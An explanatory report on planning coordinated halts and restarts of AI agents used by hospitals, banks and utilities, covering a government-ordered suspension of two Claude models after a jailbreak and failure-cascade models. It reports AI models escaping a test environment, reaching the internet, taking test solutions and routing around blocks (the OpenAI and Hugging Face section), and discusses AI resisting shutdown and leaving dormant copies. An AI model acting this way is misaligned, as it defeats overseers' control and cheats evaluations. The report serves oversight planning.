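# Planning a coordinated halt and safe restart of widely deployed AI systems

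## What would be halted, and why the restart matters as much

A coordinated halt is a deliberate, temporary suspension of AI systems that many organisations use in their daily work. The hardest systems to halt are AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts so that they can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Halting a chatbot leaves questions unanswered, but halting an agent may leave a payment half made, and someone has to find that payment before the agent runs again. Hospitals, utilities and banks have begun to give agents such tasks, so a plan for a halt has to cover the stop, the hours without AI and the return to service.

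A halt switches off AI systems already in use and may leave training untouched. It harms patients and bank customers, sometimes within hours. A pause in AI development stops companies from training new models while existing ones keep working, and it mostly burdens the developers, over months. Public debate tends to confuse the two. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and within days the company's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches, as Hall recounts in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026).

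### What "off" means for one agent

A hospital might use an AI agent to reorder supplies. Every night the agent reads the stock records, works out which wards will run short of saline or gloves, compares prices and places orders up to a spending limit. Larger orders wait for a buyer's approval. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, but it rarely owns the model. A provider runs the model, often in a cloud company's data centres, and sells access to it. Whenever the agent has to make a decision, a program at the hospital sends the stock figures to the provider, which runs the trained model to produce a reply. This step is called inference. The program then acts on the reply through tools, such as a function that submits an order form, and signs in to the supplier's website with credentials from the hospital.

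If the provider stops inference, the agent and every other customer's agent on that model get no replies and take no further steps. Orders sent an hour earlier still stand, and the deliveries still arrive. The cloud company can cut the power or the network connection, which also takes down whatever else runs on those machines. The hospital has finer controls. It can stop the program without affecting other hospitals. It can revoke the agent's credentials, so that the agent keeps drawing up orders but no supplier accepts them. Or it can remove only the ordering tool and keep the agent as an adviser, with a clerk placing orders from its list.

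Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has no way to shut it down. Only the people running each copy can stop it. This is a large part of why a halt is harder at scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one is close to impossible.

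A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without causing further harm. For the supply agent, "off" is a safe state, at least while the shelves are full. "Off" may not be safe for an agent that adjusts the flow of power through a grid, so the planner has to name another state, such as holding the last setting until an engineer takes over. The work also needs a fallback, which is whatever does the job while the AI is off: an older or simpler model, conventional software, or people. The hospital could go back to a fixed rule (reorder when fewer than 200 boxes remain) or have a clerk order by telephone. The clerk counts as a fallback only while the hospital still employs someone who knows the suppliers.

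### What could call for a halt

The simplest case is a faulty update. A provider changes its model, every deployer receives the change at about the same time, and a hundred hospitals could order pallets instead of boxes on the same night. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that one supplier's bad update could make trading systems at several financial institutions misjudge risk at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the more general point that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. The remedy for a faulty update is at least familiar, since the provider can usually go back to the previous version.

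A vulnerability shared by many deployers is harder to handle, because the reason to halt arises before most of them have been harmed. If someone discovers that outsiders can steer a widely used agent, every deployer must choose between switching off a system that seems to work and running it exposed until it is repaired. In criminal misuse, the system may be working as its makers intended, but for a criminal. If the provider can tell criminals from legitimate users, closing the criminals' accounts may be enough, and a halt for everyone would mostly harm legitimate users. Lastly, a system may act against its operators, working around the limits they set or resisting their attempts to stop it.

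These situations call for different kinds of stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the cases where recovery is still possible into accidental and adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, the trouble comes from the way systems interact, for example when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, and it ends once someone breaks the connection. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to the response.

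Circuit breakers suit accidental incidents. They are installed in advance, trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that suspend share trading in a crash. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes escalation, in which officials authorise each step, from isolating one system to shutting down infrastructure, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. After a circuit breaker trips, engineers find and remove the cause, then restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. After an adversarial incident, they also have to consider that the system may have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere that could start when the restrictions lift.

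Most halts would respond to incidents far milder than the catastrophes in that paper, and a faulty update is not a loss of control at all. The distinction still applies, because it depends on whether anything is working against the responders. Criminal misuse is therefore adversarial even when the AI is obedient, since the criminal will adapt. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper does not explain how responders would recognise which kind of incident they face, and in the first hour a clumsy retry and a deliberate evasion can look alike. The paper also recommends that a compromised circuit breaker default to disconnection, which is sound for a data centre but dangerous for a deployer whose safe state is not "off".

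### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced some of their usual safeguards. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it the week before, without knowing which model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

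OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to their discovery on 19 July. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI quarantined it and paused one stage of training on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In the terms used here, OpenAI carried out a pause. Its products stayed available to customers throughout, so no hospital or bank had to cope with a halt.

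The incident doesn't fit neatly into either of Gruetzemacher's categories. OpenAI describes models fixed on a narrow testing goal, which is different from setting out to escape human control. But the agents did work around controls, and they found other routes when engineers closed one. For anyone trying to stop such a system, that adaptation matters more than which goal the system was pursuing.

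Two days after the disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the means to suspend those models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, its responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That default suits a research run, where an unnecessary stop wastes money and time, but a hospital could adopt it only if a fallback were ready within the same 30 minutes.

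### How widely essential services use agents

The most detailed figures come from British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes a survey, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most agents advised people, but 46% of firms had agents that executed actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents that acted broadly on their own. For each of the most sensitive jobs, such as executing trades or initiating payments, at most 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year.

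Most agents still can't move money without a person's involvement, so a halt today would leave many firms slower but working. The concentration of suppliers is more worrying. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three companies account for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A firm that lacks this understanding and relies on its supplier would struggle to judge for itself whether a suspended system was fit to restart.

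Hospitals started later. The research firm KLAS found just one organisation using agents among the healthcare organisations it interviewed for a December 2025 report (HIT Consultant, 2025). Adoption has grown since, though by how much depends on what surveys ask. In a survey covered by EMARKETER's *Agentic AI becomes top 2026 priority for providers, insurers*, 61% of technology executives at health systems and insurers were building or implementing agent projects, a figure that includes projects not yet used with patients. Deloitte found that about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% ran it across the whole organisation (HIT Consultant, 2026).

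Energy companies report deeper use, with 27% of energy and utilities companies in an S&P Global survey describing agentic AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation. These are self-reports, and they don't show what the agents may do unsupervised. Where utilities use AI matters more for planning a halt. T&D World reported that an April 2026 Deloitte survey of executives at 60 US utilities found outage management among the most mature uses. A halt during a storm would therefore remove help when the utility needed it most.

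Across the wider economy, adoption is growing fastest at large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Many other organisations depend on these large ones. However, all these figures measure adoption, not how long a service could run without agents.

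### Too late, or back too early

A simple inequality shows why the restart belongs in the decision to stop. Let H be the harm that decision-makers expect if they leave a suspect system running, and assume that a halt would prevent it. The halt costs c for each hour without the system, lasts T hours, and carries an expected cost R from a restart that goes wrong. The halt is worth its price when

H > c × T + R.

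Dependence raises c, and a good fallback lowers it. T and R depend largely on how well people can judge and carry out a restart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region's hospitals lose £1 million for every hour without their agents, and that R is £4 million. If a rehearsed restart takes six hours, the halt makes sense once the expected harm passes £10 million. If nobody has rehearsed and the systems stay off for three days, the threshold rises to £76 million. Evidence that would justify a halt in the first case is much too weak in the second, so officials without a rehearsed restart will wait for more evidence while the harm spreads.

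Gruetzemacher, writing about catastrophe planning, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the threshold for drastic containment should roughly match the damage containment would do, and that leaders are more likely to act if they know society can bear it. Commercial pressure also discourages a halt, because shutting a system down disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial. There is also no agreed trigger for overruling them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

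Once the system is off, the same hourly cost becomes a reason to restart it before anyone understands what went wrong. OpenAI restarted too early in this way two weeks before its public disclosure, with only research at stake. On 4 July, heavy activity by its agents knocked out an internal software service. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. In late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the outage did not grasp the significance of this. By 8 July the agents were doing both again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

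The investigation itself may need AI. OpenAI reports that when its staff made contact, Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion and reconstructing events with its own open-source models. A halt that also covered those models would have slowed the investigation and so lengthened T.

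## The June 2026 suspension and return of two Claude models

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had ordered the shutdown, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost 19 days. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

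Anthropic had launched both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look dangerous. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

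### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time that day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving further detail (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

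That deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still running. Anthropic received the written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, and he set a script to send it a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the model last replied just before 9:58 pm and that the next request failed at 9:59.

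Reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice therefore refer to the phone call. The shutdown came nine hours after that call and 4 hours 38 minutes after the letter. Anthropic's executives spent part of the evening arguing to officials that the jailbreak was simple and also worked on other models. A provider that had already decided to shut down its models could presumably do so much faster.

The speed also depended on the company's consent. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Anthropic's own staff turned the models off.

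### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide halt

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a government licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers, though it did not explicitly require a shutdown.

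The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address may indicate which country a customer is in, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore had to cut off all customers to be sure of excluding every foreign national.

This outcome was intended, according to one official. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the official says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. But even an official who wanted a narrower halt would have got the same result, because a provider can exempt only the users it can identify.

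### What users met

The suspension disrupted users of Anthropic's own apps less than companies that had built Fable 5 into their software. In the apps, new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, while Fable 5 sessions already in progress ended with an error, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The companies' programs received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, but Anthropic did not redirect their requests, so someone had to change the model's name in each program that lacked an automatic substitute. An agent halfway through a task on Fable 5 at 9:59 pm lost access to the model at that step.

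Resellers passed the halt on to their customers. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day and left the other Claude models running. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return, so they had to choose between an open-ended wait and rebuilding on another model.

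There is little evidence that the suspension caused actual harm. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a first-hand account of having to abandon a software project that had been going well, because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, lost access to both models while evaluating them.

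The most serious complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The claim may overstate the harm, since plaintiffs use such language when seeking an urgent court order and Legion could still use the older Claude models.

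Nolan cites the member of Parliament Al Carns as saying that British hospitals had been using Fable 5. Carns was making a point about Britain's lost technological leadership, and Nolan mentions no harm to patients. Serious dependence would have been surprising after three days. Many businesses had not switched the model on, since GitHub left it off for corporate customers until an administrator enabled it. In the inequality above, the hourly cost c was low because the model was new and a fairly good fallback was already running on the same provider's machines. The case is poor evidence of how a hospital would manage if it lost a model it had relied on for two years, or if every model from one provider stopped at once.

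### The danger, as each side saw it

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and said that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the order was also partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

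Officials took no such action against other companies' models, on the grounds that none was as capable as Mythos. This is reasonable, since the same gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software flaws than any other model.

Anthropic replied that the gap was tiny. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted mostly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

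The company added that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It had tested the safeguards with the government before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that it had received approval to deploy. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

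Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, although it was testing its own product. Officials were worried more broadly about what a hostile intelligence service might get out of the same model with more effort. Anthropic's comparison can't settle that, and nearly two weeks into the halt the government had still not publicly explained its concern.

### The dispute over the legal instrument

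Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on anything like this scale. The letters are quick to use because they require neither public consultation nor approval from other departments. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place. He insisted that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call.

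Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

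The main objection is that using a model over the internet isn't an export. A user in Paris sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's trained parameters stay on the provider's machines. The department took this view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. Another objection is that the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality.

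Defenders of the order have two possible replies. One is that access to a model gives away the technology itself, because rivals can train their own model on a better one's answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The existing rules do not count showing a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the human-readable code from it.

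The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He adds that a ban on all foreign access would still depend on a factual question, whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Legion challenged the department's authority in a federal court in Washington, but the department lifted the controls a week later. A short halt may well end before any judge rules on it.

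### Nineteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. By Thursday, however, the press was reporting that a deal was being worked out.

Part of the difficulty was that officials had given different accounts of what would end the halt. On the first night, one told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks suggested that Anthropic could end the matter by fixing the jailbreak. Other press accounts had officials demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak,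 but it had no control over the government's defences and no way to provide safeguards that nobody could bypass. In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick which criteria he would apply and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The decision depended on repairs and promises. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that two government bodies disagreed: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of the agencies approved them one by one. Anthropic gives a more favourable account, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true if officials wanted more than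 strong safeguards.

### The return

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public version, but the government could name every organisation that would use it. The public version had to wait until officials trusted its safeguards.

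The same letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned early on that export controls could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick's order had done so for two weeks.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the next day Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide and to Vercel. Anthropic promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Glasswing partners outside the approved list, many of them abroad, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned. Most paying subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this plan to a shortage of computing capacity. On 20 July Anthropic made the model a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions.

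Anthropic trained a new classifier for the restored service. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to list substitute models in case a request is blocked. A program that ran smoothly on 12 June could therefore have requests refused on 1 July, even though the model itself had not changed, and a deployer that reconnected it without testing would have discovered this in live use. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

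*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Separately, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so officials could test both before a broad release.

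Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. Officials concerned about everything else the model could do might have scored it higher. The companies would have to agree on whether to count those other abilities before the scale could prevent a repeat of the June dispute.

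## How to find out what depends on AI, and how failures spread

Before officials halt a model that hospitals and banks have used for years, rather than three days like Fable 5, they need to know which services would stop and which others would stop as a result. For decades, engineers have studied how failures spread, mostly in power grids. Their methods start from a list of dependencies, and few organisations have a complete one for AI.

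### Four kinds of interdependency

An ordinary dependency runs one way. For example, a hospital depends on its AI provider, but losing the hospital would hardly affect the provider. When two systems depend on each other, they have an interdependency, and a failure can return to where it began and make things worse there. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts interdependencies into four kinds: physical, cyber, geographic and logical. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) applies the same four kinds to one-way dependencies. Most links between AI and essential services are probably still one-way.

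Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs a material product of the other, as a railway and a coal-fired power station do. An AI data centre needs electricity and often cooling water, so physical dependence runs in at least one direction. An infrastructure has a cyber interdependency when it needs information that reaches it over a network. A grid operator has one if it relies on an AI model in a data centre for advice on which power stations to run. If the data centre draws its electricity from the same grid, each depends on the other, and this circular dependency can block a restart once both are down.

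Geographic interdependency comes from physical proximity. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. Neither depends on the other, but destroying the bridge would cut both. Similarly, two rival AI providers may rent space in the same data centre. A hospital that uses one as a backup for the other would lose both if someone halted the site by cutting its power.

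Logical interdependency covers the remaining links, many of which depend on human decisions. When petrol is cheap, for example, more people drive on holiday and cause traffic jams. In an AI halt, a hundred companies whose ordering agents had stopped might all phone the same wholesaler on the same morning. No network diagram shows that link, and the wholesaler may not use AI at all. Penn State World Campus reprints the four definitions for a health care course and tells students to study the systems behind a hospital together as well as one at a time. Studying systems together is probably the only way to find logical links.

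### Calculating how far a loss spreads

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a table of what each industry buys from every other. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted the table to failures, and Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, developed the method further. Inoperability is the share of its normal work that a sector can't do, from 0 (everything works) to 1 (nothing does). The model is one equation:

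q = A\*q + c\*

Here c\* lists the direct loss in each sector, and q lists the total loss once the sectors have affected one another. A\* is a table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j gives the inoperability that a complete failure of sector j would cause in sector i. Solving for q gives

q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse adds up the direct losses, the losses they cause, the losses those cause in turn, and so on.

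Suppose that a halt hits three sectors that use agents: power dispatch (deciding which stations generate), payments and logistics. With invented coefficients and direct losses of 5%, 20% and 30%, the equations are:

- Power dispatch: q₁ = 0.1q₂ + 0.05
- Payments: q₂ = 0.3q₁ + 0.1q₃ + 0.20
- Logistics: q₃ = 0.2q₁ + 0.4q₂ + 0.30

The losses build up in rounds.

| Sector | Direct loss | After one round | After two rounds | Total loss |
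|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power dispatch | 5.0% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Payments | 20.0% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| Logistics | 30.0% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 42.1% |

Logistics loses another 12 percentage points, mostly because hauliers and warehouses can't pay or collect money. An official who counted only the direct losses would miss more than a quarter of the damage and so underestimate the hourly cost of the halt.

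The calculation also helps planners decide where to put a fallback. Each point of direct loss in logistics leads to a total loss of 1.16 points across the three sectors, compared with 1.64 for payments and 1.72 for power dispatch. If a fallback could prevent ten points of direct loss in either payments or logistics, payments would be the better choice, even though logistics has the largest direct loss. This assumes that a point matters equally in every sector, and a planner might reasonably weight them differently.

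The coefficients are the weak part. Haimes and colleagues can draw on US Bureau of Economic Analysis tables of what industries buy from one another. Spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI, because a hospital may pay very little for a model it can't do without. The coefficients also change during an outage. A warehouse with two days of printed delivery schedules loses almost nothing in the first hour but a great deal on the third day. The 2005 paper includes an extension that follows recovery over time, and *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the table of coefficients change with the state of a power network and a water network. Applying either method to AI would first require someone to collect data on how much organizations depend on it.

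### How two coupled networks collapse

In the inoperability equation, doubling the direct loss always doubles the total loss. Haimes and Jiang treat this linear version as a first approximation, and it fits some networks badly because they keep working as damage grows and then collapse suddenly. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) explains how this can happen when two networks depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them.

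In their model each station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. A station or computer works only while its partner works and while it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Smaller fragments count as dead. The cascade, a failure that spreads from one component to those that depend on it, then runs as follows:

1. Some stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
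2. The gaps break the power network into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the control network. Computers outside its largest piece stop and take their stations down.
4. The power network breaks up further, and the rounds go on until one of them removes nothing or no large piece remains.

If nodes (stations or computers) are linked at random, with an average of k links each within their own network, a single network collapses when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls to 1/k. Two fully coupled networks collapse when that share falls to about 2.455/k. With k = 4, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it collapses, while the coupled pair can lose only 39%.

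The coupled pair also fails with less warning. In a single network, the largest cluster shrinks smoothly to zero. In the coupled pair, 31% of the nodes still work just above the threshold, and none do just below it.

The paper's equations also describe how a collapse unfolds. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial failure, slightly too few to prevent collapse when k = 4, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the next four rounds. The loss per round keeps shrinking to about 1.4 percentage points, then grows again, and by the fifteenth round no nodes are working. Anyone watching during the slow middle rounds could easily conclude that the worst was over. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same plateau in simulated networks of 128,000 nodes.

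A few highly connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but they make coupled networks more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. A large AI provider that relies on one small supplier for its login system would be such a hub.

The other, more encouraging result from Havlin and colleagues concerns networks in which some nodes can work without their partners, as a server with an emergency power supply can. The collapse is still abrupt when 80% of nodes depend on a partner, but it is gradual when only 10% do. Fallbacks may therefore protect more than the organisations that have them. If enough organisations have one, a collapse that would have been sudden could be slow enough for people to deal with.

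### What happened in Italy in 2003

Havlin and colleagues open with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003, which they attribute to the coupling between the power and communication networks. They include a map on which one failed power station shuts down four servers, which isolates three more, until more than half the system has failed. The map shows a simulation on Italian data, not the actual failures that night, and the simulation assumes that every server draws its power from the nearest station.

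The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, gives a different account. At 3:01 am a heavily loaded Swiss power line discharged into a tree and disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because so much power was flowing through the neighbouring lines. One of those lines was carrying about 110% of its rated load, which it could sustain for about 15 minutes.

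The Swiss operators did not know about that limit. At 3:11 they telephoned the control centre in Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. The reduction took effect ten minutes later and was too small. At 3:25 the second line also discharged into a tree. Twelve seconds later Italy had lost its connections to the rest of the European grid, and two and a half minutes after that its own grid collapsed.

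Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs, and the investigators considered switching off those pumps the right response to the loss of the first line. Operators were used to doing this in emergencies, but the Swiss and Italian control centres had no formal procedure or agreement for it.

None of UCTE's four main reasons for the blackout is a failure of the communication network. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, cite reports that communication failures hindered the restoration, but point out that prolonging a blackout is different from widening it. The blackout is therefore poor evidence for the coupled-network model it motivated. It is better evidence that operators can have a working remedy without knowing how long they have to use it, which in this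 case was 15 minutes.

### Where simple network models mislead

When a power line fails, its current shifts to every parallel path and may overload a line hundreds of miles away, so failures do not spread from one node to the next as an infection does. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. They removed nodes and compared the number of generators each remaining node could still reach with the size of the blackout in a simulation of the power flows.

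The two results were only loosely correlated (0.48 across all the simulations and 0.21 for random failures). Many disturbances that broke less than 10% of the connections still caused very large blackouts. The amount of power a node carried was a much better guide to blackout size. Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of the system on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for ten of the least busy. A map of AI dependence that only counts links would probably mislead in the same way, since an agent that approves one large payment run each night may matter more than 500 agents that draft emails.

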